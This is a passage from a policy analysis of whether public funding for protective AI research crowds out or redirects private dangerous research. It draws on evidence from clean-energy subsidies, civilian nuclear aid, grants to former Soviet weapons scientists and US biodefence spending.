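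Frontier AI has some features of such a race, and the research may also create dangerous capabilities. The kind of research companies add or drop therefore matters as much as the amount.

Suppose a government spends £100m on protective AI research, and 2 per cent of companies' AI research is protective, the same as the Institute for Progress's estimate of the share of published AI papers on misuse and misalignment. The programme's effect depends on how companies respond.

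| How companies respond | Total change in protective research | Change in other AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Spend £52m more, divided in the usual way | +£101m | +£51m |
| Spend £600m more, divided in the usual way | +£112m | +£588m |
| Cut £50m, divided in the usual way | +£99m | −£49m |
| Cut £50m of protective research only | +£50m | None |

If companies spend £52m more, the programme raises net risk only if a pound of other AI research adds more than about twice as much harm as a pound of protective research prevents. That seems unlikely, because much of the other research would be harmless. If they spend £600m more, the threshold falls to about a fifth as much harm. A strong private response, which most economists would call a success, therefore makes the programme more likely to raise net risk.

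The most worrying response may be for companies to cut their own protective research. Public money most easily replaces private work that closely resembles what it funds, and the large Czech firms appear to have used grants in this way. A developer might close a biosecurity team because a public laboratory now does similar work, and use the savings to train a larger model. If the government spent £100m and the developer cut £50m, spending on protection would still grow by £50m, but the £50m saved could increase the threat.

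The existing studies cannot show which of these responses is most likely, because none of them measures how dangerous the research is. Moretti and colleagues count a pound that an aerospace company spends on a safer engine the same as a pound it spends on a missile. Azoulay and colleagues count patents, and Fieldhouse and Mertens measure innovation and productivity.

David and Hall doubted that governments could use public research to crowd out only the private research they dislike. Officials would have to know exactly which work was excessive, and the public researchers would have to be as good as the private ones. David and Hall preferred to change the rewards that cause the race, or to make tax credits less generous for each additional pound of research. The equivalent for AI would be to reduce what companies gain from being first. Grants to universities would hardly affect that gain.

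They made an exception for research that a government does first to prevent a company from owning the result. In the mid-1990s, the National Institutes of Health experimented with patenting in genetics after a private company tried to patent fragments of genes. A similar policy could keep a vaccine design or a tool for repairing software available to everyone. It would not work for a dangerous capability, because developing one first would not prevent others from developing it too.

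A funder can influence how companies respond more easily than it can predict their response. It could require a company that receives a grant to maintain its own spending on protection, and pay only for work beyond that level. To enforce this, it would need to know what the company spent before and agree on what counts as protection. It could also fund neglected work, such as detecting new diseases in wastewater, where there is little private research to replace. Neither approach would draw money away from dangerous work. For that to happen, companies would have to move money from one kind of technology to another, which economists have studied more closely in clean energy.

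## Whether clean energy subsidies redirected innovation

Governments that want companies to develop clean energy instead of fossil fuels have used three kinds of policy. Research grants pay people to invent technology, such as a better battery. Deployment support pays people to use it, for example through a discount on electric cars or a guaranteed price for solar power. Carbon pricing charges people for burning fossil fuels, usually through a tax or permits that companies must buy.

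Grants make clean inventions cheaper to develop, deployment support gives them more customers, and a carbon price makes competing dirty technologies more expensive. All three can attract researchers to clean technology, but evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

### How a temporary subsidy can tip the choice

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) built the standard economic model of this problem in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In each period, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they go where they expect the larger profit. High prices attract them to the less advanced technology, whose output is scarce. A larger market and a better starting point attract them to the more advanced one, because each invention builds on earlier ones. If the two technologies are substitutes, research goes to the more advanced one. Dirty technology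 starts ahead, so without any policy it receives all the research, its lead grows, and pollution eventually causes an environmental disaster.

The size of the leader's advantage depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch. If coal power becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to solar power, and buyers respond by using 3 per cent more solar power relative to coal, ε is 3. Suppose that scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, and ignore a small adjustment for inventions made in the current period. The profit from clean research, as a share of the profit from dirty research, is then

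(A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where A_c and A_d are the quality of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third.

If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology and ε is 3, clean research earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research. A government would have to raise the profits from clean research by about 150 per cent to make scientists indifferent between the two. Suppose a slightly larger subsidy moves them all to clean research, so that clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year while dirty technology stands still. After 20 years, a subsidy of about 50 per cent is enough. After about 35 years, clean technology has caught up, and scientists keep working on it without a subsidy.

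In the model, the government adds to the profits of successful clean inventors, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that paying part of the cost of clean research would have the same effect.

Moving scientists to clean technology does not always stop pollution. With α at one third, a temporary subsidy can prevent disaster if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, all research moves to clean technology, but people use more and more of the dirty kind as the economy grows, so the government has to regulate permanently. If ε is below 1, the two technologies are complements, meaning people need both. A temporary subsidy then has no lasting effect on research, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

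Even after all research switches direction, what people use changes slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated the best policy using figures for world energy. Clean energy took 30 years to reach 90 per cent of production when it could easily replace dirty energy (ε = 10), but more than a century when substitution was harder (ε = 3), even though all research had switched immediately. Delaying the policy did further harm because dirty technology's lead kept growing. With ε at 10 and a low discount rate, a ten-year delay was as harmful as a permanent 8.5 per cent cut in consumption.

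### Why the model pairs the subsidy with a carbon tax

Companies that burn coal ignore the damage they do now, and scientists ignore how their inventions will help later inventors. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend a carbon tax to reduce current pollution and a research subsidy to change the direction of invention. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be much higher. In one simulation with ε at 10, the tax had to start 40 times higher without the research subsidy than with it.

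A research subsidy alone leaves existing power stations running as before until clean technology overtakes them. It may prevent an eventual disaster without offsetting the harm in the meantime, which may keep rising for decades. Even with both policies and ε at 10, the simulated temperature rose slightly before falling, and took about 90 years to return to its pre-industrial level.

### What changed research at car companies

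In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested part of this theory using data on 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

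The researchers used fuel prices, including tax, as a proxy for a carbon tax. They estimated how much each country's price mattered to a firm by counting the patents the firm had taken out there before 1986. If a firm had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices counted twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Firms in the same industry therefore faced different price changes, mostly because countries changed their fuel taxes at different times.

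When a firm's fuel price was 10 per cent higher, it applied for about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones a year later. Higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents, which is consistent with firms responding to the cost of running each kind of car. The effect of fuel prices on clean patents was less robust than the effect on dirty ones, and was indistinguishable from zero under one older statistical method that Aghion and colleagues consider unsuitable for their data.

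A firm's past patents also influenced what it invented next. A firm with 10 per cent more past dirty patents produced about 5.6 per cent more new dirty ones but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. The direction of a firm's innovation also followed that of other inventors in the countries where its own inventors were based. In a simulation that kept fuel prices at their 2005 level, accumulated clean knowledge did not overtake dirty knowledge until well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent rise in fuel prices brought that date forward to 2020.

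The results for public research money were much less encouraging. Aghion and colleagues found no clear link between government spending on energy-efficient transport research and patents on clean cars. They did find that 10 per cent more spending was associated with about 0.8 per cent more "grey" patents, which cover ways to make combustion engines more efficient. Most of the money was meant for efficiency, so these results do not show that grants for electric cars would have failed. They suggest that firms did the research the government paid for but did not go on to replace the combustion engine.

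More efficient engines may not reduce pollution, because people may drive more when petrol cars are cheaper to run. Manufacturers can also use the improvement to make cars more powerful instead of saving fuel. Aghion and colleagues cite a study in which the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5 per cent between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80 per cent.

The study measured patents rather than emissions. A firm can patent a clean car and never sell it, so even a large shift toward clean research may have little effect on pollution for years. The study also did not test deployment support separately.

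### Whether clean patents replaced dirty ones

A firm can expand clean research without cutting its other research, so growth in clean research does not by itself show displacement. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) found that more energy research in the American economy did not reduce research in industries that did little energy research, such as food. The results were ambiguous for industries that did a lot.

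Popp and Newell then examined individual firms' patent applications from 1970 to 1999. At about 30 firms with alternative energy patents, each additional alternative energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent on other technologies. They stated this result with little qualification in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website. In the paper, however, the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and they warned that their method of isolating cause was weak. They found no such effect at 13 firms in the car industry, but that sample may have been too small to reveal one.

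A government hoping for displacement wants this kind of crowding out, provided that firms give up harmful research. At 12 oil companies, the share of patents on refining fell as the share on alternative energy rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Between 1973 and 1987, patents on drilling showed a similar pattern. These correlations are weak evidence because the shares must total 100 per cent, so a rise in one must reduce others. The numbers of patents in all these categories tended to rise and fall together.

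About two thirds of the oil companies' "alternative energy" patents concerned turning coal into gas or liquid fuel. These fuels could make a country less dependent on imported oil, but they were not clean. A government that paid for alternative energy in general could therefore have moved research from one fossil fuel to another. Similarly, AI funders who define protective research too loosely could move research from one dangerous capability to another.

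The study did not test whether subsidies caused the change, and energy prices were also very high in the 1970s. Popp and Newell expected research subsidies to have little effect without policies that required large cuts in emissions. They cite a survey of Austrian firms after the government set new limits on certain polluting chemicals. Most of the firms had cancelled or postponed other research to do more environmental research, so the limits displaced research without a grant.

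### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that scientists can move freely between clean and dirty technology. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how hard it is to get scientists to change topics, using the National Institutes of Health's calls for research on particular subjects. He compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied.

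Scientists cared about the money, but they cared much more about how close the topic was to their existing work. Being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

An early version of the study put the cost of a small change in research direction at an extra $1m a year, four times the usual funding, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). A summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) also gives $1m but describes it as an increase of about 65 per cent, so the proportion is uncertain. ACSH's example of a small change is a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and methods. Many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant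 ended.

In the published version, Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth their cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

If redirecting an established scientist costs an extra $1m a year, a programme of £25m a year could redirect roughly 30. AI researchers may cost less to redirect because safety and capability work need similar skills, but a company could win them back just as cheaply. Funding students before they choose a subject may cost less and have a longer-lasting effect.

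Myers's scientists returned to their old subjects, which also shows that a temporary subsidy must leave scientists with a reason to stay in the new field. In the clean energy model, they stay because clean technology has become the more profitable choice. A grant for AI safety research creates no such reason unless companies or governments will pay for the work afterwards.

### Where a safer AI design could be a real substitute

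A tool for testing an AI model does not replace the model in the way that solar power replaces coal power. It is more like an invention that reduces pollution from existing machines, a case that Acemoglu and colleagues considered. In that case, subsidies could still prevent disaster, but they had to be permanent, and they slowed economic growth by taking scientists away from other work. Governments would also have to pay for inventions that repair the environment directly, because nobody in their economic model could profit from them.

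The AI examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how readily buyers would switch between them.

| Relation to the harmful technology | Energy example | Possible AI example | What a subsidy does in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitute | Solar power instead of coal power | A model trained without data on dangerous pathogens instead of one trained with it | Moves research permanently, even if the subsidy is temporary |
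| Weak substitute | Slower transport that uses less energy | A system that only answers questions instead of one that carries out tasks | Moves research, but use of the harmful technology keeps growing |
| Add-on | A device that reduces an engine's pollution | A filter that blocks harmful requests | Works only while the subsidy lasts |
| Public protection | Removing carbon dioxide from the air | A vaccine against an engineered virus | Pays for work that companies would not do |

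Most of the protective research that governments fund belongs in the last two rows. It can still reduce harm, but it needs a permanent budget and gives companies no reason to stop developing dangerous capabilities. An add-on may even increase the use of those capabilities, much as a more efficient engine encourages driving. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had this effect if Habryka was right that it made chatbots easier to sell.

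Some safer designs could be close substitutes for most customers. A bank or a school loses almost nothing if its model knows little about viruses. A programmer can write new software in Rust instead of a less secure language, although this replaces vulnerable software rather than a dangerous model. Companies might also choose between two equally capable models, only one of which has reasoning that people can read.

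Such a choice costs the government least to influence while the two designs are nearly equal. In the formula above, with ε at 3, a safer design that is 95 per cent as good as the more dangerous one needs a subsidy of about 7 per cent, compared with 150 per cent for one that is half as good. A government that waits until companies have spent years improving the more dangerous design may be unable to afford the subsidy.

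Deployment support could help more than a research grant. If a national health service promised to buy only models trained without dangerous biological data, developers would have a larger market for those models and more reason to improve them. The equivalent of a carbon tax would be a charge on the danger itself, but governments can measure carbon in tonnes and have no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. Making developers pay for the harm their models cause would be a rough alternative, though a company could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Strict limits on dangerous designs could also make companies switch to safer ones.

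Displacement is harder in AI than in energy, partly because progress on the safer design often improves the dangerous one as well. For example, a better way to train a model without pathogen data would probably work just as well with the data included. In the example where clean technology took 35 years to catch up, dirty technology stood still. If each 2 per cent improvement in clean technology also improved dirty technology by 1 per cent, catching up would take about 70 years. If it improved dirty technology by the full 2 per cent, clean technology would never catch up.

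The other difference is who keeps using the dangerous version. Pollution falls no matter which household gives up coal power. An earlier version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* even found that regulation in only one of two groups of countries might prevent a global disaster if the substitutes were close enough. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs the knowledge that the safer model lacks, so the safer model is no substitute for them. Even if 95 per cent of customers switched, the threat might hardly fall at first. It would fall later if losing most of their market led developers to stop improving the dangerous version and withdraw it, but they could not withdraw a model that anyone could already download.

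## Civilian nuclear aid and grants to former weapons scientists

Governments have used civilian science before to try to stop dangerous weapons from spreading. From the 1950s, the United States and other nuclear powers gave countries reactors, fuel and training, increasingly in return for a promise not to build bombs. In the 1990s, Western governments and Japan paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research at home so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Both policies tried to displace weapons work by offering an alternative, whether a civilian nuclear program that a government might value more than a bomb or a different job for a scientist.

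### What nuclear aid did to the spread of weapons

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in a 1953 speech to the United Nations, and the policy became known as Atoms for Peace. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) recounts that he wanted to reduce both the risk that countries would use nuclear weapons and the risk that more countries would acquire them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a formal bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were guaranteed the right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects these countries' facilities.

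The same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. An enrichment plant, which concentrates the type of uranium that reactors use as fuel, can also make uranium for bombs. A reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs once a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

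This is the same kind of spillover that critics fear from civilian AI research, but the pattern could also reflect which countries signed the agreements. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to befriend their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. An enemy's enemy is already in a dispute and may want a bomb with or without aid. Governments that secretly wanted weapons also had a reason to sign civilian agreements. Researchers can control for a country's rivalries and past conflicts, but not for its leaders' private intentions.

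Four specialists responded in the same journal a year later, and the exchange includes Fuhrmann's reply (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had linked the spread of weapons to a much narrower kind of help in his book *Exporting the Bomb*. He studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. The difference matters to anyone who funds dual-use research, because a government can share most of its civilian science and withhold a few items if only sensitive help is dangerous. Deciding what to withhold is harder if training and research reactors are dangerous too.

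### Whether power reactors lead to weapons

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked whether countries that build power reactors become more likely to seek nuclear weapons. His main data begin in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to an electricity grid. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it was operating or building a power reactor.

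| What Miller measured | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which a country faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

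The percentages in the first row, which seem to support Fuhrmann, represent only about four weapons programme starts in countries with energy programmes and eleven in countries without them. Rich industrial countries are also more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs. Once Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of seeking weapons were 40 per cent higher with an energy programme, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries with an industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one. In seven of his nine main analyses, countries with energy programmes had lower odds of seeking weapons, though none of the nine results was clearly different from zero.

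The order of events also counts against a strong link between energy programmes and weapons programmes. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never sought weapons. Ten others sought weapons while they had an energy programme, but five of them, including France and South Korea, had started the weapons programme first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

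With so few cases, Miller's results are good evidence against a very strong link but cannot rule out a moderate one. Reclassifying one country would greatly change the second row of the table. North Korea had power reactors under construction for about a year before it acquired the bomb, and Miller counted it as having no energy programme. If he had counted it as having one, the success rates would have been 5 of 10 with an energy programme and 2 of 7 without.

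### How the two studies can both be right

Miller counted reactors instead of the agreements that Fuhrmann counted. He lists more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are also among the seven countries he lists as having sought weapons without an energy programme.

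The same countries can therefore support opposite conclusions. For Fuhrmann, Iraq is evidence that civilian aid leads to weapons if it signed its agreement before it sought a bomb, but for Miller it is a country that sought a bomb without an energy programme.

Miller did not control for cooperation agreements, because an energy programme might lead to weapons partly by bringing a country more agreements, and controlling for them would have hidden that part of the effect. This choice should have favoured Fuhrmann's view, but Miller still found no clear link between energy programmes and weapons.

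He attributes the difference to the size of energy programmes, which are much larger than most nuclear aid. Both give a country skills, but a country that receives training and a small research reactor has little to lose if its supplier withdraws, while one that gets much of its electricity from imported nuclear fuel has a great deal to lose.

### Why a large civilian programme can restrain a government

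Nuclear energy programmes attract attention because they involve regular purchases from foreign companies, large buildings that satellites can photograph, and usually international inspections. To test whether this attention exposed weapons programmes, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated a country's weapons programme much less often when it also had an energy programme.

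However, they overestimated it much more often. About 37 per cent of assessments were accurate with an energy programme and 33 per cent without, so civilian reactors seem to have made the agencies more suspicious but not much better informed. Suspicion may still be enough to bring pressure on a government. The declassified assessments may be misleading, since officials choose what to release.

Some countries avoided this attention by working in secret. Israel built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help, and American intelligence did not learn of its weapons programme until a few years later. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed. In 1983, the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to build a bomb by the 1990s.

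Civilian programmes also make sanctions more painful. When Miller wrote, 31 countries produced nuclear electricity, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. His clearest example is Taiwan, where officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over their nuclear work. Most said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

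Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a source of plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, its reactors depended on heavy water from the United States, which Sweden could not use for military purposes without violating the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors that used ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. These reactors produced plutonium less suitable for bombs, and their fuel came from the United States on condition of inspections. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose this safer design, much as governments subsidise clean energy.

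Miller accepts that Sweden and Taiwan are easy cases for his argument, because both were friendly with the United States. Four countries acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes, and in each case sanctions were weak or absent. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. It imposed them on India and Pakistan but waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid.

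Civilian programmes also leave many countries able to build weapons later. Miller cites data on 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programmes, that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities but never acquired nuclear weapons. They have so far chosen not to build a bomb, but some could do so fairly quickly. Their restraint may weaken as other suppliers replace the United States. Only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017 were export sales by American companies.

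Miller concludes that nuclear energy programmes make weapons technically easier but politically harder to acquire, with a net effect close to zero. In the formula for net risk, the spillover raised the threat (T), and monitoring and sanctions brought it back down. This would mean that the safeguards offset the danger the civilian programme itself created, but not the wider danger of nuclear weapons, which existed before Atoms for Peace began.

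The restraints came from governments that feared the spread of nuclear technology and attached conditions to sharing it. Research funding without conditions would have the spillover but not the restraints. A government that gives AI researchers time on its computers can cut them off if they misuse it, much as a supplier can stop sending reactor fuel, but it can't cut off access to results once they are published.

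### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether AI competitors could strike a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their preliminary working paper models a race between a leader and a laggard. Research benefits each of them along the way, but some discoveries harm both, and the first to reach a final milestone wins a large prize. Under the bargain, the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries.

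Neither side could trust a deal in which the leader simply pays the laggard to stop. Suppose the leader has made ten discoveries and the laggard seven. If the laggard stops in return for yearly payments, the leader may be ahead by twenty to seven a few years later. The laggard can then no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment at the start fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

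If the leader shares discoveries instead, the score might be twenty to seventeen. The laggard could still return to the race if the leader broke the agreement, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work even when neither side can perfectly observe the other's actions. Sharing also saves both sides from duplicating research and lets the laggard learn from the leader's mistakes.

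When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind may have too little to threaten the leader with, while one close behind may prefer to try to win.

The treaty is their main historical example. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, and they think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to build them. They also credit other causes, including the protection some countries get from nuclear-armed allies.

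Public research could give a government something to offer in such a bargain, because it may have no right to share a private company's discoveries. But a bargain over AI would need a line between what the leader shares and what the laggard gives up. In nuclear technology, governments can draw that line at enrichment and reprocessing. AI has no equally clear line, so sharing a general training method could advance the work that the laggard had agreed to avoid. The bargain also depends on the laggard being able to resume that work, which is a weakness if the sharing breaks down.

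### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost most of their income. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. In 1996, employees of Chelyabinsk-70, the country's second-largest nuclear research centre, had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation", according to a memo from the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia. Western governments feared that some of these people would go to work for countries that wanted such weapons.

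The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began work in March 1994. Institutes proposed civilian projects that involved weapons scientists, the host government approved the proposals, and the funding countries checked them for quality and dual-use risks. The Center then paid the scientists' salaries directly into their bank accounts, free of tax.

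*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998) reports that by mid-1998 the Center had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175m, involving 21,000 scientists and engineers. This is about $8,300 per person, including equipment and other costs, for projects that lasted two and a half years on average. At that price, the funders could reach a large share of the people they were worried about.

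Alessi and Lehman call the Center a success because it kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. But the number of scientists it paid does not show how many would otherwise have left. Many of the scientists had families in Russia and did not want to move, and some might have found other civilian work.

### What the scientists said they would do

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) tried to measure the effect of Western grants on scientists' intentions. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes and asked whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

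Of the scientists with a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25 per cent of those without one. If each group had about 300 people and the sample was random, the true gap was probably between 7 and 19 percentage points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the grants may not have caused it.

Scientists who win Western grants differ from those who don't. They may speak better English, have more contacts abroad and have better prospects at home or in the West, all of which would make a job in North Korea less attractive. Comparing them only with unsuccessful applicants would remove some of this difference, because those applicants also wanted Western money, but the 25 per cent figure also includes people who never applied. Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to move than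 those who had only Russian grants. This comparison is somewhat fairer, since both groups had won funding, though not necessarily against the same competition.

The answers are also only statements of intent. A scientist who relies on Western money has a reason not to tell a Western-funded survey that he would work for Iran. Many people who would consider a job would not accept it, so the share who would have gone is probably much smaller than either percentage.

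The survey also missed the scientists who mattered most to the Center. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let Ball and Gerber into its institutes, which included the main nuclear weapons laboratories. Most of the scientists the Center supported were nuclear weapons scientists, according to Alessi and Lehman. In the institutes that the survey did reach, scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to move as their colleagues. The same might be true in the ministry's laboratories, but people there had rarer skills and might have received much better offers.

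The American State Department's programme for the Center paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. These ties are a reason to want confirmation from someone with no stake in the programme, though they do not make the results wrong. The results included the unwelcome finding that about a fifth of all the scientists would consider moving.

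Even if the grants halved the number of willing scientists, they might not have halved the danger. Suppose a foreign weapons programme needs ten experts and can approach a thousand. It would have more than enough recruits whether 250 or 120 of them were willing. The grants would still help if they forced recruiters to search longer and risk exposure, or if they kept the few scientists with the rarest knowledge from leaving.

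### A stronger test of what grants can do

A private programme from the same period provides better evidence that grants changed scientists' careers. The financier George Soros funded grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who just met a cut-off in the eligibility formula with those who just missed it. For scientists near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled publications. They also made scientists significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects were long-lasting.

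Ganguli's comparison deals with self-selection far better than the survey does, and she measured what scientists did rather than what they said they would do. But she did not measure the risk that they would work on weapons.

A grant that keeps a former weapons physicist in a laboratory also keeps his skills fresh. If he took a job in a bank instead, he would still have stopped working on weapons, and his skills would slowly go out of date. The grant reduces the threat only if he would otherwise have gone to work for a dangerous employer, or if civilian research keeps him in contact with people who would notice if he did.

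### Whether the grants helped Russia's own weapons research

Some members of the US Congress objected that aid to Russian scientists would strengthen the Russian military. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) examined this objection. Grants from the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) covered about half of a typical researcher's time, and most of the scientists still worked at institutes that did weapons research. US government auditors had pointed out that the scientists might spend the rest of their time on weapons. At Arzamas-16, one of the main nuclear weapons centres, the ISTC supported about 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time.

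The Council's committee found no evidence that the Center's money had supported military work. This answers only part of the objection, because a grant can help the military without funding weapons work directly. Suppose an institute has $10m for salaries and plans to spend $2m of it on civilian research. If a foreign grant pays for that research instead, the institute can spend its own $2m on weapons. Paying scientists directly makes it harder for an institute to divert the grant, but the institute can still cut what it pays them for civilian work.

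How much money the grants freed depends on what Russia would have paid otherwise. In the mid-1990s, many institutes could not pay their staff, so a grant for civilian work often replaced no Russian spending. The objection became stronger as Russian finances recovered. By then the Center had also helped keep together teams that might have broken up, and the Russian government could put them back to work on weapons.

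The Center's officials replied that they wanted to reduce the risk that scientists would sell their knowledge to other countries, and had never tried to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. By that standard, a physicist who spent half the week on Russian missiles and half on reactor safety could count as a success, though he would be half a success at best to someone who wanted less weapons research in Russia. An AI programme would face the same choice of standard, since a researcher with a public grant might spend half the week on safety and half making models more capable.

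### When grants can draw people away from dangerous work

The Center had unusually favourable conditions. Its scientists had time to spare because their institutions had little money for any work. A few thousand dollars made a real difference to their lives. Many preferred to stay in Russia, and Ball and Gerber found that they generally felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research. The West feared that foreign governments would hire the scientists, but many did not want to work for those governments.

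Ganguli similarly concludes that research grants can bring high returns when funding is scarce relative to the number of skilled people. She contrasts her results with earlier studies in which grants had negligible effects. Funding was scarce in this way after the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving a large scientific workforce and almost no money to employ it.

Today's AI labour market is close to the opposite, because companies offer leading researchers far more than governments can pay. Their work is also legal and prestigious, and they can do it without leaving their country or colleagues. A public grant may make more difference to people with AI skills whom the leading companies have not hired, such as graduates in poorer countries or specialists who have lost their jobs. However, only some of them would otherwise have done dangerous work.

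Even in favourable conditions, short grants may not move weapons scientists permanently into civilian work. The National Research Council noted that one or two years of support was not enough. The Center therefore also tried to prepare scientists for commercial research, but the Council found that it had only limited success. Russian industry was too weak to buy much of what the scientists could invent.

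Conditions in AI could become more like those in Russia if investment collapsed and companies laid off many of their researchers. A government would then have to act quickly. The Center did not open until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union ended, because the Russian parliament refused to consider the agreement on it. By then, most of the 75 per cent fall in state science funding had already happened, and scientists had gone through the worst of it without the Center's help.

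## What public spending on biological defence achieved

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The US government responded with a large and lasting increase in spending on biological defence. Most of the money went to protection rather than to drawing scientists away from weapons work, the aim of the grants in Russia. The spending is therefore mainly evidence about whether public research can raise p, the share of harm prevented.

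### What the money bought

The American health department's biodefence spending rose from $294m in 2001 to about $4bn in 2005, according to the White House chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian biodefence spending across the federal government at $78.8bn from 2001 to 2014, including the budget request for 2014. Annual spending was between $5.5bn and $6bn in most years after 2005.

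Only $13.9bn of this went to programmes with no other purpose. The rest also served ordinary medicine and public health, for example by preparing hospitals for any kind of disaster. The main purchases were:

- Vaccines and drugs. Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, had $5.6bn over ten years to buy medical products that had few other customers. By 2024 it had funded 39 products and bought 27 of them, according to ASPR's *Project BioShield* (2024), a summary by the health department's preparedness office. They include vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola.
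- Stockpiles. The government asked for $510m for its national store of medical supplies in 2014 alone.
- Surveillance. BioWatch, a network that tests the air for dangerous organisms, received $747m between 2007 and 2014.
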